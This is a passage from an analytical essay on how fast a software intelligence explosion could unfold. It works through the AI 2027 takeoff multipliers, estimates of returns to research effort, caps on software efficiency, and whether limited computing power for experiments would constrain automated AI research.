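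The comparison between 5 and 10 years is more telling than the extremes, because few people could say with confidence which is right. Suppose in both cases the superhuman coder arrives one human-only year after AI matches the median researcher, leaving 4 or 9 years of work to reach the superhuman AI researcher. The whole takeoff then lasts about 10 months in the 5-year case and 2.8 years in the 10-year case. Six months of the difference come from the extra work before full automation, and the other 17 months come from what that extra work implies about the stages after it.

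The estimate of past research matters just as much, since only the ratio counts. If 20 years of research had gone into the median-level AI instead of 10, a 5-year step would raise the total by only a quarter, and the two later gaps would shrink to 14 and 37 years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also express the two cases as returns to research effort, *r*. They count the step from the median to the best researcher as about a factor of 5 in research progress, or 2.3 doublings. If the step takes 5 years, those 2.3 doublings came from 0.6 of a doubling in total research, so *r* is about 4. If it takes 10 years, they came from one full doubling, and *r* is 2.3. In a post about its later model, the AI Futures Project said the team had "crudely estimated" *r* by working backwards from the first gap. The estimate is therefore not independent evidence that progress above the human level would be fast.

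### Where the multiplier of 5 comes from

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that superhuman coders would do the coding in AI research about a hundred times faster than the company's staff. Research as a whole would speed up much less, because people would still have to wait for experiments to finish, interpret the results and decide what to try next. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore list ways fast, cheap coding could get more research out of the same chips, and guess a factor for each.

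The largest gain comes from reallocating computing power. A company today might give its best team a fifth of its chips. Giving that team all of them would make it perhaps only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote the next piece of code. If writing code took almost no time, the team could run experiments back to back and go nearly five times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this would make research overall 1.5 to 3 times as fast.

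They allow a factor of 1.2 to 2 for running smaller experiments when those are enough, and another 1.2 to 2 for wasting less computing power on bugs and unattended overnight runs. More elaborate experiments add a factor of 1.1 to 1.5. But copies of one AI share the same blind spots, which might reduce the speed by up to a fifth. Multiplying all the factors together gives 5.8, with a 90% range of 3.4 to 10.

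They cut the coder's multiplier from 5.8 to 5, partly because the same method gives 417 for the next step, the superhuman AI researcher. They reject 417 as too high and replace it with estimates based on surveys. They have no such replacement for the coder, so the slowest part of the takeoff depends on the multiplier with the least support.

A survey that they use elsewhere suggests why the method overestimates the speed-up. Respondents separately estimated the effects of fewer bugs, better experiments and so on, and the product of their estimates averaged about 14. When asked directly for the overall speed-up, the same people gave an average of about 5. If the coder's 5.8 were inflated to the same degree, the real figure would be close to 2, and the step to a superhuman AI researcher would take almost nine months instead of five.

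### Where the multiplier of 25 comes from

A company with superhuman AI researchers would have 30 times as many researchers, each working 30 times as fast, which is 900 times the labour. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect research to go only 25 times as fast, mainly because the computing power for experiments stays the same.

One way to reach the figure of 25 starts with speed alone. If everyone in the company works 30 times as fast, each person has a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of their own working time. To estimate how much that would slow them down, Kokotajlo and Lifland used an informal Slack poll in which AI safety researchers said how fast they could work with a tenth of their computing power. The median of six answers was 60% of normal speed. Two of the six came from one respondent, who estimated normal speed for theoretical work and half speed for empirical work.

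Research at the leading companies needs more computing power than most safety research, so they lowered the 60% to 40%. They then extended this from a tenth of the computing power to a thirtieth and got 22%, and 30 × 22% is about 7. (The formula they give, 0.4 raised to the power log 30 ÷ log 10, comes to 26%, for a product of nearly 8.) Without the reduction from 60% to 40%, the same formula gives a factor of 14, and the final multiplier would be about twice as high.

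A related question, asked in an informal Twitter poll, drew 185 responses. It asked people how much faster they would go with ten times as much computing power, and the median answer fell between 1.2 and 2 times. But the calculation depends on what happens when computing power gets scarcer, and the data on that came from the six answers.

Three further adjustments turn the 7 into a forecast for superhuman AI researchers:

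- Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies progress by 3. The extra labour can check experiments before they run, watch them and stop them early, or pursue topics that need few experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated this by brainstorming.
- Making every researcher as good as the best one multiplies it by 2.5.
- The loss of diversity, when most of the researchers are copies of one another, roughly halves it.

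The product is 26, with a 90% range of 8 to 139.

The 2.5 comes from a survey they ran between November 2024 and March 2025. They asked friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median of eight answers was 6.25 times, compared with the 4 that Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed beforehand. They assumed that a real company, which already employs a mixture of people, would get half of this gain by moving to all-best researchers. Because the gain is multiplicative, half of it is the square root of 6.25, which is 2.5.

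Another method uses interviews from Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). In March 2024 the interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each colleague, with the same skills and 30 times the speed, while computing power kept growing as usual. Their forecasts ranged from three years of progress in two years to sixty years of progress in three, a speed-up of 20. One thought three years' worth of progress would take about four months but ten years' worth would take three or four years, so the speed-up would fall from 10 to about 3 as the work went on. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. Forethought found the interviewees through its researchers' professional contacts and considers their views most representative of people who expect fairly quick progress.

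Kokotajlo and Lifland summarise the answers as a speed-up of about 5. They double it because the question was about AI progress as a whole, and roughly half of that comes from more computing power rather than better software. They then multiply by 2.5 because the AIs they consider are all as good as the best researcher, which gives a speed-up of 24.

They were surprised that the two routes agreed so closely, and settled on 25. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both routes use the same factor of 2.5, which came from eight friends. Without that factor, the match is between a poll about scarce computing power, adjusted by judgement, and an average of five interviews whose answers differed by more than a factor of ten.

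The higher multipliers also rest on those eight friends' answers. When they considered only research taste, leaving out engineering, their median answer was a factor of 3.25 between a company of median researchers and a company of the best. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such steps above the best human, and 3.25² is about 10, so the multiplier rises from 25 to 250. Superintelligence is another 1.25 of these tenfold jumps away, which would multiply the 250 by about 18. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected returns to fall by then, so they chose a factor of 8 and got 2,000.

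All of this assumes that greater research skill keeps producing gains well above the level of the best human. They argue that these gains show no sign of levelling off at the top of the human range, and that it would be a coincidence if the best living researcher were close to the best possible one. These points suggest that there is some room for improvement but don't show how much. They compare themselves to a caveman wading into the sea and wondering how deep it gets miles from the shore.

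### How much of it is judgement

In December 2025, the forecasters added a disclaimer that their forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment, and involves high levels of uncertainty". They think this is unavoidable when forecasting takeoff speed, because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from. In a later podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland called the human-only years the biggest weakness of the method, since it is hard even to know how to ask someone about them. Kokotajlo supplied some of the ideas behind the estimates, and Lifland roughly extended those ideas to the later milestones.

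The arithmetic supports his view. The simulation treats each multiplier as a single known number, which its makers list as a limitation. At the central values, the takeoff lasts ten months. If the 25 were really 8, the low end of the range from the first route, and the two higher multipliers moved in proportion, the takeoff would last about two years. If it were 139, the high end, the takeoff would last about four months. That range is wide, but much narrower than the range from varying the work by a similar factor.

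In the more pessimistic ending of *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, nine months after the superhuman coder. This timeline is not an independent check on the takeoff forecast. Lifland told AXRP that the forecast helped to space the milestones in the story, but otherwise mainly explained the team's reasoning.

The essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* argues that most of the guesses build on the ones before them, so confidence in the final date should be well below confidence in any single step. Its author also could not follow the argument for the 95 years. A member of the *AI 2027* team replied in the comments that they agreed with this part of the essay, but not with its later objection that some research tasks will resist acceleration.

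The unit is also a problem. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that AI may eventually make discoveries that human researchers would never have made, just as Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years without matching the best chess programs. For such a discovery, the human-only years and the progress multiplier would both be infinite. In principle this doesn't affect the forecast, because calendar time depends only on the ratio between them. But the forecast takes the years from an extrapolated curve and the multipliers from surveys of colleagues. If the curve understates the work at the highest levels, the surveys would not correct the error.

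The team also asked four professional forecasters from an outside company, FutureSearch, whose median estimate was 0.55 years from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, compared with 0.3 in the forecast. Three of them estimated the next gap, assuming that a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027. They expected it to take a year, more than three times as long as Kokotajlo and Lifland did.

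These forecasters' median for the same gap was 11.5 human-only years of work, well below the 19 in the forecast. Dividing work by time gives an average speed of about 12 times the human pace, though this is only a rough guide because the medians come from three people. The corresponding figure for Kokotajlo and Lifland is more than 60. The two groups disagree mainly about how fast AI could do the research.

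Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025) explain FutureSearch's reasons in *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*. Real experiments can take weeks, months or years to give results, and researchers cannot decide what to do next until they have them. Researchers and programmers, human or AI, also need to know a great deal about their organisation and colleagues to make sensible trade-offs. And a company might not devote most of its resources to AI for its own use. When the paper was written, OpenAI was talking more about revenue from consumers than about transformative AI. A company that rents its best models to customers has fewer chips left for research.

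## Whether each advance makes the next one easier or harder

Once AI does all the research, better AI gets more research done each month, but each improvement tends to take more research than the last because researchers usually find the easy ones first. Progress speeds up if the first effect is stronger, which means the returns to research effort, *r*, are above 1, and slows down if *r* is below 1. Kokotajlo and Lifland inferred their value of *r* from a single early gap, while other researchers have tried to measure it from the history of AI.

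### From research effort to doubling times

Let *R* be all the research effort ever spent on AI software, and let *A* be the software's efficiency, the amount of ability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power. The usual assumption is that efficiency rises as a power of the accumulated effort. With units chosen so that both start at 1,

$$A = R^{\,r}$$

Doubling the total effort makes the software four times as efficient if *r* is 2, but only 1.4 times as efficient if *r* is 0.5.

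To double *A*, researchers have to multiply *R* by $2^{1/r}$. Each doubling therefore starts with an *R* that is $2^{1/r}$ times as large as the previous one did, so it needs $2^{1/r}$ times as much new research. The factor $2^{1/r}$ is the *g* from the earlier series of chip doublings.

As long as humans do the research, more efficient software does not give a company more researchers. Under full automation it does, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers once the software is twice as efficient. Each doubling then needs $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the last and has twice the workforce to do it, so the time it takes, relative to the last, is

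$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}$$

At *r* = 1.9, for example, each doubling needs 1.44 times as much research as the one before, so twice as many researchers finish it in 72% of the time the previous doubling took. The table gives the results for several values of *r*, with times as multiples of the first doubling's duration.

| *r* | Each doubling, relative to the last | Time for a thousandfold gain | Time until the series ends | Exponent in the growth equation |
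|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 | never | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | never | 1 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 1.17 |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 1.47 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.75 |

Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current pace. A thousandfold gain then takes 11 months at *r* = 4, 15 months at 1.9, 28 months at 1.2 and more than nine years at 0.8. Lowering *r* from 4 to 1.9 adds less than half a year, while lowering it from 1.2 to 0.8 adds almost seven years. Forecasters who agree that *r* is well above 1, and agree on the length of the first doubling, therefore have little reason to argue about its exact value. The exact value matters more in Kokotajlo and Lifland's method, where a lower *r* came with a slower start and lengthened the whole schedule.

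The ratio in this model cannot fall below one half. It equals one half in Yudkowsky's 1996 series, where improvements do not get harder to find.

Diminishing returns are easy to overlook when AI help is still modest. The AI Futures Project found this mistake in the model that *AI 2027* used for the years before the superhuman coder. The model implicitly assumed that if AI help permanently doubled researchers' output, it would permanently double the pace of software progress. Under the equation above, AI help has to keep growing to sustain the faster pace. Otherwise, the pace doubles at first and then falls back towards the old rate, because the extra research adds to the total that each further doubling has to exceed.

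The last column of the table is there because writers use the letter *r* for two different things. Differentiating $A = R^{\,r}$, with the workforce proportional to *A*, gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = r\,A^{\,2 - 1/r}$$

up to a constant that sets the unit of time. Ord writes the growth equation as $dA/dt = kA^r$, so his *r* is the whole exponent. Both versions have a threshold of 1, but away from it they differ. An *r* of 4 in the sense used here is 1.75 in Ord's, and someone who mistook his 1.75 for returns to research effort would expect a noticeably slower takeoff.

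Ord also questions the use of a power law at all. If *A* grows at a rate of *A* log *A*, each doubling is always shorter than the last, but *A* never becomes infinite in finite time, as it does under a power law with *r* = 1.9. The two curves would still be hard to tell apart over the first ten doublings. Starting from *A* = 2, a thousandfold gain takes about 3.5 times as long as the first doubling, which is almost exactly the same ratio as under the power law.

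### What the history of AI research suggests

To measure *r*, researchers need the growth rates of efficiency and research effort. If both rates have been steady for long enough, *r* is the first divided by the second.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) did this for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error. They measured effort by the number of papers published each year, using a public database that sorts papers by topic. They measured efficiency using existing estimates of how quickly each field had reduced the computing power or data needed for a given result. Their central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models.

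The uncertainty in *r* is large. The 90% range for language models is 1.07 to 3.2. The ranges for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.1 and 0.38 to 2.7, and both include values at which progress would fade. The five-year step from median to best researcher in the *AI 2027* forecast implies an *r* of about 4, which is above all three ranges. The AI Futures Project later reported that the forecast had set *r* at 2.77 in one place and 1.56 in another, both within the range for language models.

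Counting papers is a crude way to measure research. The Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, uses residual connections, a technique that owes a good deal to work in computer vision. A count of language papers misses that work, but including every computer vision paper would count too much, since most of them contributed nothing to language models.

Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, based on OpenAI's records from 2022 to 2025. The company's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models roughly tripled. In continuous growth rates these are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. To combine the two inputs, they weighted computing power by its share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget, with $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research computing, gives a share of 59%. A broader count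 gives 75%, and they settled on 67%. The result is

$$r = \frac{1.1}{0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85} \approx 0.96$$

This estimate is just below the threshold, but it leaves out universities and other companies, whose ideas OpenAI also uses. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI has, so including it would lower the growth rate of effort and raise *r*. If total effort had grown 2.2-fold a year instead of the 3.2-fold implied here, *r* would be about 1.4, which is high enough for an explosion instead of a fizzle. The right correction for outside research is uncertain.

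The measurements of efficiency are no better. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for each field and had to assume it was constant, although the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have raised it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also raises the possibility that much of the measured gain came from better data or from methods that help only at large scale.

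That last possibility would bias *r* upwards. The Transformer improves results a lot in large training runs but only a little in small ones. Companies increased their computing power and improved their methods during the same years, so analysts may have credited software with gains that would not have appeared on a fixed supply of chips. Chan and colleagues describe this bias, but they also list reasons the true value could be higher. Most estimates cover only the first, most expensive phase of training and leave out later refinements and the tools that let a model act as an agent.

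A more basic problem is that all these estimates assume that labour can replace computing power for experiments. Under a simple assumption about how far this substitution can go, Ho and Whitfill would cut each of their values by two-thirds, which puts all of them below 1.

### From *r* to a date

Suppose that labour can replace it after all. Chan and colleagues use the results from the three fields to calculate how quickly progress would speed up. They start from today's pace, with training efficiency doubling every 4.5 months through better software alone, and let each doubling take 76% as long as the one before. After about eight and a half doublings the pace is ten times what it was. Adding up nine terms of the series gives

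$$4.5 \times \frac{1 - 0.76^9}{1 - 0.76} \approx 17 \text{ months}$$

By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The 76% does not follow from the table above. Chan and colleagues average the three fields to an *r* of 1.39, for which the table's formula gives 82%. The difference comes from an extra parameter in their growth equation,

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

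where *E* is the research workforce. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and λ measures how much a larger workforce adds. In this equation *r* is λ/β. It still decides whether progress speeds up, but λ also affects how quickly it does so. Each doubling takes $2^{\beta - \lambda}$ times as long as the last, which reduces to the simpler formula only if λ is 1.

λ averages 1.40 across the three fields, and β averages 1.01. Taken literally, a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. That is hard to believe, because researchers duplicate one another's work and get in one another's way, which is why economists normally assume that λ is at most 1. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic and say the data are too poor to estimate the two exponents separately. They hope that the ratio of the two is more reliable.

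If it is, and *r* stays at 1.39, the tenfold speed-up takes as long as the table shows for each value of λ, again starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months.

| λ | Effect of doubling the researchers | Each doubling, relative to the last | Months to a tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.6 times the progress | 0.76 | 17 |
| 1 | 2 times | 0.82 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 0.91 | 44 |

The forecast of a year and a half is optimistic on this point, but its starting pace may well be pessimistic, because it assumes that the first generation of fully automated researchers would need the same 4.5 months as today's staff, although there would be vastly more of them. By Chan and colleagues' own estimate, OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, and a model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on research that takes a person one working day. That would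 be equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

If progress became five times as fast as soon as that workforce arrived, the first doubling would take 27 days. With each doubling taking 76% as long as the last, progress would reach ten times today's pace about two months later. The size of this initial jump, which *r* does not measure, matters more than any plausible change in *r*.

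The equation may also fail when the workforce grows that fast. Economists developed it for whole economies in which the number of researchers and their productivity rise by a few percent a year. It puts no limit on how much research can happen at once, so an infinite workforce would make infinite progress immediately. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current state of the software limits how much new researchers can add. Ho and Whitfill think this version deals with the problem, though it is even harder to fit to data.

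Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson still concluded from evidence of this kind, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Ho and Whitfill consider a software intelligence explosion plausible at face value, but they expect to learn little more from reanalysing the same records. They would rather run experiments, such as training models in ways that separate the effects of better data and better algorithms.

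### More researchers or better ones

Greater efficiency can let a company run more copies of an AI it already has, because each copy needs less computing power for the same performance. It can also give the company a more capable AI using the same computing power.

The growth equation fits best when an advance reduces the computing power needed to run an AI researcher. If a company halves that requirement, it can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. But the published estimates of *r* mostly use training efficiency, which is based on the computing power needed to produce an AI of a given ability. Doubling training efficiency lets a company train a more capable AI on the same chips, so using these estimates requires an assumption about how many ordinary researchers that improvement is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling training efficiency is worth doubling the number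 of researchers, and admit that this is questionable.

Whether progress speeds up depends heavily on this assumption. If each doubling of efficiency multiplies the value of the workforce by $2^c$, each doubling takes $2^{1/r - c}$ times as long as the last (with λ at 1), so progress speeds up only if *r* is greater than 1/*c*. If doubling efficiency is equivalent to having four times as many researchers, *c* is 2 and *r* only needs to be above 0.5. If it is equivalent to having only 1.4 times as many, *c* is 0.5 and *r* must be above 2, which is higher than the central estimate for any of the three fields.

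There are good arguments for a high value of *c*. An unlimited supply of mediocre researchers might never have the idea that one exceptional researcher has. Ho and Whitfill argue that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, would have had little effect on the world. If ability matters this much more than numbers, forecasting models that count copies underestimate how fast research would go.

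Anyone who measures the research workforce by its intelligence should measure the results of research by intelligence too. Intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, so the same effort would count as producing less progress, which means a lower *r*. Nobody has a scale of intelligence that could show whether this outweighs the effect of measuring the workforce differently.

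Ord says that the standard models describe an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, and that no one has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence. He still finds them useful as a rough lower bound, because AIs doing research could always work on making themselves cheaper to run, and would presumably work on becoming more capable only where that was a better use of their time. The argument is sound, but the bound is only as reliable as the estimate of *r* for running costs, which is the *r* that researchers have not measured.

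### Speeding up through better judgement

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 avoids the conversion into numbers of researchers. The AI Futures Project considers research taste a more natural unit and expects better taste to be the main cause of any software intelligence explosion.

Suppose a company can run a fixed number of experiments each month. Once AI has automated all the coding, making coding more efficient adds little, because the number of experiments limits progress. The AI's taste can still improve, meaning how well it chooses experiments and draws lessons from them. Better taste lets it learn more from the same number of experiments, which speeds up software progress, and the better software produces an AI with even better taste.

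The model's builders calculate the strength of this loop from three quantities:

- how much more the best human researchers get out of each experiment than median ones do,
- how quickly AI's research taste improves as its effective compute grows, and
- how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

They then ask whether taste alone, with no extra chips and no further gains in coding, would make each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed come sooner than the last. They call this a "taste-only singularity". In the median case it does not happen, because each doubling takes about 20% longer than the one before:

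$$2^{\,0.315/0.248 \,-\, 1} \approx 1.21$$

This has the same form as the earlier ratio, with 0.315/0.248 in place of 1/*r*. It corresponds to an *r* of about 0.79, though here research speed is doubling, not efficiency. In the *AI 2027* forecast, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

The uncertainty around the median is more informative than the median. In 38% of the model's runs the doublings get shorter, and in 17% they shorten at least as fast as they did in *AI 2027*. Early progress is also correlated with later progress. Of the runs that produce a superhuman coder as early as 2027, 35% have a steeper acceleration than *AI 2027* did, twice the share among all runs. This is partly because some of the same quantities drive progress before and after full automation, and partly because the builders assumed that an AI that improves quickly at coding is likely to improve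 quickly at research taste. Under this model, the early arrival of coding ability is therefore evidence for a faster takeoff.

Most of the change from *AI 2027* comes from the second quantity, how fast research taste improves. The builders estimated it from how quickly past AI systems moved through the range of human ability on a variety of measures, which is a broader basis than working backwards from one guessed gap. But those measures cover skills that people know how to score, and nobody has a good test of research taste. Taste could improve more slowly than those skills did, because feedback on research decisions is rare and ambiguous, or faster, if it comes with general ability.

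Even if the median has no taste-only singularity, AI can still reach superintelligence in the full model. The doublings from taste alone get longer, but the model adds growing supplies of computing power and some continued gains from coding. Its simulated takeoffs range from ones that last a few months to ones where progress fizzles out until the company gets more chips. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff than on the dates of earlier milestones. He thinks disagreements about how to model a takeoff currently matter more than evidence about any single number in the model.

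### Where the gains run out

*r* cannot stay above 1 forever. Any fixed task requires some minimum amount of computation, and as software approaches that minimum, further research yields smaller and smaller gains. At the minimum, doubling the research effort gains nothing, so *r* is zero.

Epoch AI has capped software gains at a factor of 10,000, or about 13 doublings, while Davidson has allowed a factor of $10^{12}$, or about 40 doublings. The next table shows what each cap implies if *r* stays constant until software reaches it. Times are again multiples of the first doubling time, and the pace is relative to the starting pace.

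| *r* | Time to 10,000-fold | Pace on arrival | Time to $10^{12}$-fold | Pace on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 48 | 0.1 | 5,300 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 13 | 1 | 40 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 7.2 | 4.6 | 9.1 | 100 |
| 1.9 | 3.5 | 78 | 3.6 | 480,000 |

At *r* = 1.9, raising the cap from 10,000-fold to $10^{12}$-fold adds only about a twentieth of the time that the first doubling took. The explosion would end on nearly the same date under either cap, but what exists on that date would be completely different. The formula is unrealistic at the higher cap, where it implies a pace 480,000 times today's, because a training run cannot finish in seconds. At *r* = 0.8, the choice of cap hardly matters either, because progress slows so much that even the lower cap would take 18 years to reach if the first doubling took 4.5 months.

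Letting *r* decline gradually is more realistic. If *r* starts at 1.9 and falls by the same amount with each doubling until it reaches zero at the cap, progress stops accelerating once *r* has fallen to 1, a little under halfway through the doublings. With a cap of 10,000, acceleration stops after only six doublings, and the pace peaks at about three times its starting value instead of 78. With a cap of $10^{12}$, it stops after 19 doublings, and the pace peaks at about 40 times its starting value.

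If *r* starts at 1.2, the lowest of the three central estimates, the feedback adds very little speed. The pace rises by about a tenth with the lower cap and about half with the higher one before it begins to fall. Progress could still be much faster than today's, but nearly all of the speedup would come from the initial jump when AI took over the research.

The even decline is only an illustration, and *r* could stay high until software came close to the limit. Ord defends models with a singularity on related grounds. A curve that fits only briefly may still cover an enormous range of ability, because ability rises so quickly during that time. The question is whether that range includes superintelligence.

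In the *AI 2027* forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland treat the step from the median to the best researcher as a factor of 5 in research progress, and superintelligence is about five more steps of that size above a superhuman AI researcher. Five steps make a factor of roughly 3,000, which is within both caps. If *r* starts at 1.9 and declines evenly towards a cap of 10,000, it falls to about 0.24 by the time software has improved 3,000-fold, and each doubling takes about nine times as long as the one before. With a cap of $10^{12}$, *r* is still above 1.3 at that point and the doublings are still getting shorter. Two forecasters who agreed on today's *r* and on how far away superintelligence is, but assumed different caps, could therefore disagree about whether software alone would get there in practice.

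*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, combines guesses about the initial jump, the value of *r* and the distance to the limits of software, and lets *r* fall as those limits approach. It gives about a 60% chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Ten years at that pace would make software roughly ten billion times as efficient, an improvement comparable to all of computing hardware's gains so far. Over an improvement that large, an *r* that started above 1 could fall a long way.

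## Computing power for experiments and tasks that resist automation

Most estimates of *r* assume that extra research labour can make up for a shortage of chips. Suppose a company has 1,700 researchers and enough chips for each of them to run one experiment a day. If it replaces them with a million automated researchers and buys no more chips, it can still run only 1,700 experiments a day, so each researcher can run one about every 19 months. The wait would actually be longer, because the automated researchers would also need chips to run on.

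Tadepalli (2026) writes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers need computing power to find out which of their ideas work, and that computing power is useless without researchers to come up with experiments worth running. The million researchers would be worth having only if they could do something useful while they waited for computing power, such as working out which experiments to skip.

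### How far labour can replace chips

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, written σ. When σ is zero, its lowest value, neither input can replace the other. Suppose a company has 100 researchers who each come up with one idea a month. Each idea takes one experiment to test, and the company has enough chips for 100 experiments a month. If it hires 900 more researchers, it will have 1,000 ideas a month but still test only 100.

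At the other extreme, σ is infinite, and a researcher can always replace an experiment with thought. If a researcher produces one finding per month of thinking and each experiment also produces one, the same hiring raises the company's output from 200 findings a month to 1,100.

The usual formula for the cases in between is

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

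where *K* is the computing power for experiments, *L* is research labour, γ is the weight on computing power and *F* is the research effort they produce together. The table starts with both inputs at 1 and equal weights, then raises labour while computing power stays fixed. Ten thousand times the labour is roughly what Chan and colleagues' 20 million automated researchers would provide to a company that now has 1,700 people.

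| σ | Research effort with 10,000 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.89 | 30 | 325 |
| 1 | 100 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 3,200 | no limit |
| infinite | 5,000 | no limit |

If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of chips limits research no matter how many researchers there are. That ceiling can be anywhere from uselessly low to very high, so showing that σ is below 1 isn't enough to show that the takeoff would be slow. The ceiling also depends on the weight given to computing power. Raising that weight from a half to two-thirds lowers the ceiling at σ = 0.89 from 325 to about 30.

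When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes a product of powers. Tadepalli uses a version from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research computing power to the power 0.45. Multiplying labour by 3.5 then doubles the pace of progress. In a July note, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, guessed the same pair of numbers for when Anthropic's research would reach double speed. For 900 times the labour, the formula gives 42 times the progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier for that much labour was 25, after adjustments for the quality and sameness of the AI researchers.

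Partial substitution also raises the value of *r* needed for a takeoff to accelerate. With Greenblatt's exponents, *r* has to be above 1/0.55, or about 1.8, instead of 1. Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, 1.9, is just above that threshold, but their lowest, 1.2, is below it. If labour's exponent is only a third, as in their own correction, *r* has to be above 3.

### One set of companies, two answers

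*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to measure σ at leading AI companies. It uses staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training computing power for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering 27 company-years. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period, and σ is estimated from how strongly the companies responded by using more computing power per employee. A large increase would mean they were treating chips as a good replacement for people.

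This method gives a σ of 2.58, which means that when the price of computing halves relative to wages, a company uses about six times as much computing per employee. If so, extra labour could replace chips quite easily, and a shortage of computing power would not stop a software intelligence explosion.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced the number of calculations a company could afford with the number of experiments it could afford near the size of its largest training run. Each calculation had become cheaper, but the largest training runs had grown so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Using the same data, they now estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

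The two answers differ because it is unsettled whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. If a small experiment is as informative as it was five years ago, cheaper chips have given every researcher many more experiments. If researchers have to test ideas at close to full scale, the supply of experiments has hardly grown. More efficient software would not relieve that shortage because, as Chan and colleagues note, it reduces the cost of experiments and of the largest training runs in the same proportion. The number of full-scale experiments a company can afford therefore stays the same.

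In the second case, progress could accelerate without limit with a fixed supply of chips only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. A constant staff of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Both estimates are weakly supported. Nobody outside the companies knew how much computing power they used for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI's research spending on computing was a third of its training spending in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption weakens the second estimate most. Because the ratio is fixed, the number of full-scale experiments a company could run never changes in the data, so the data contain no example of a company running more of them with the same staff. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

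The first estimate, 2.58, is also unstable. It falls to 1.49 with only the data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of the price of computing. The paper describes the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, although it is too close to 1 to be sure the true value is below it.

### Learning more from each experiment

Researchers usually test an idea in small training runs first and extrapolate to full scale. Whitfill and Wu account for this with a multiplier. If results carry over from runs a thousandth of the size, a company can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. But in their model a constant multiplier doesn't affect whether progress accelerates, because human researchers already benefit from it. For extrapolation to make a difference, AI would have to keep getting better at it, so that the runs it needed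 kept shrinking relative to the largest ones.

Chan and colleagues think better extrapolation is plausible, since researchers can already predict a good deal from very small runs. They also accept that small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales. Epoch AI suspects that some methods help mainly at large scale, and such a method could look barely useful in a single small run. Researchers could measure the benefit at several small sizes and see it rising, but they would still have to assume the trend continues.

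Wasting less computing power would also help, but Kokotajlo and Lifland allow at most a factor of 4 in total for smaller experiments and fewer spoiled runs. A company can make that gain only once, so it would speed up the start of a takeoff but not sustain it.

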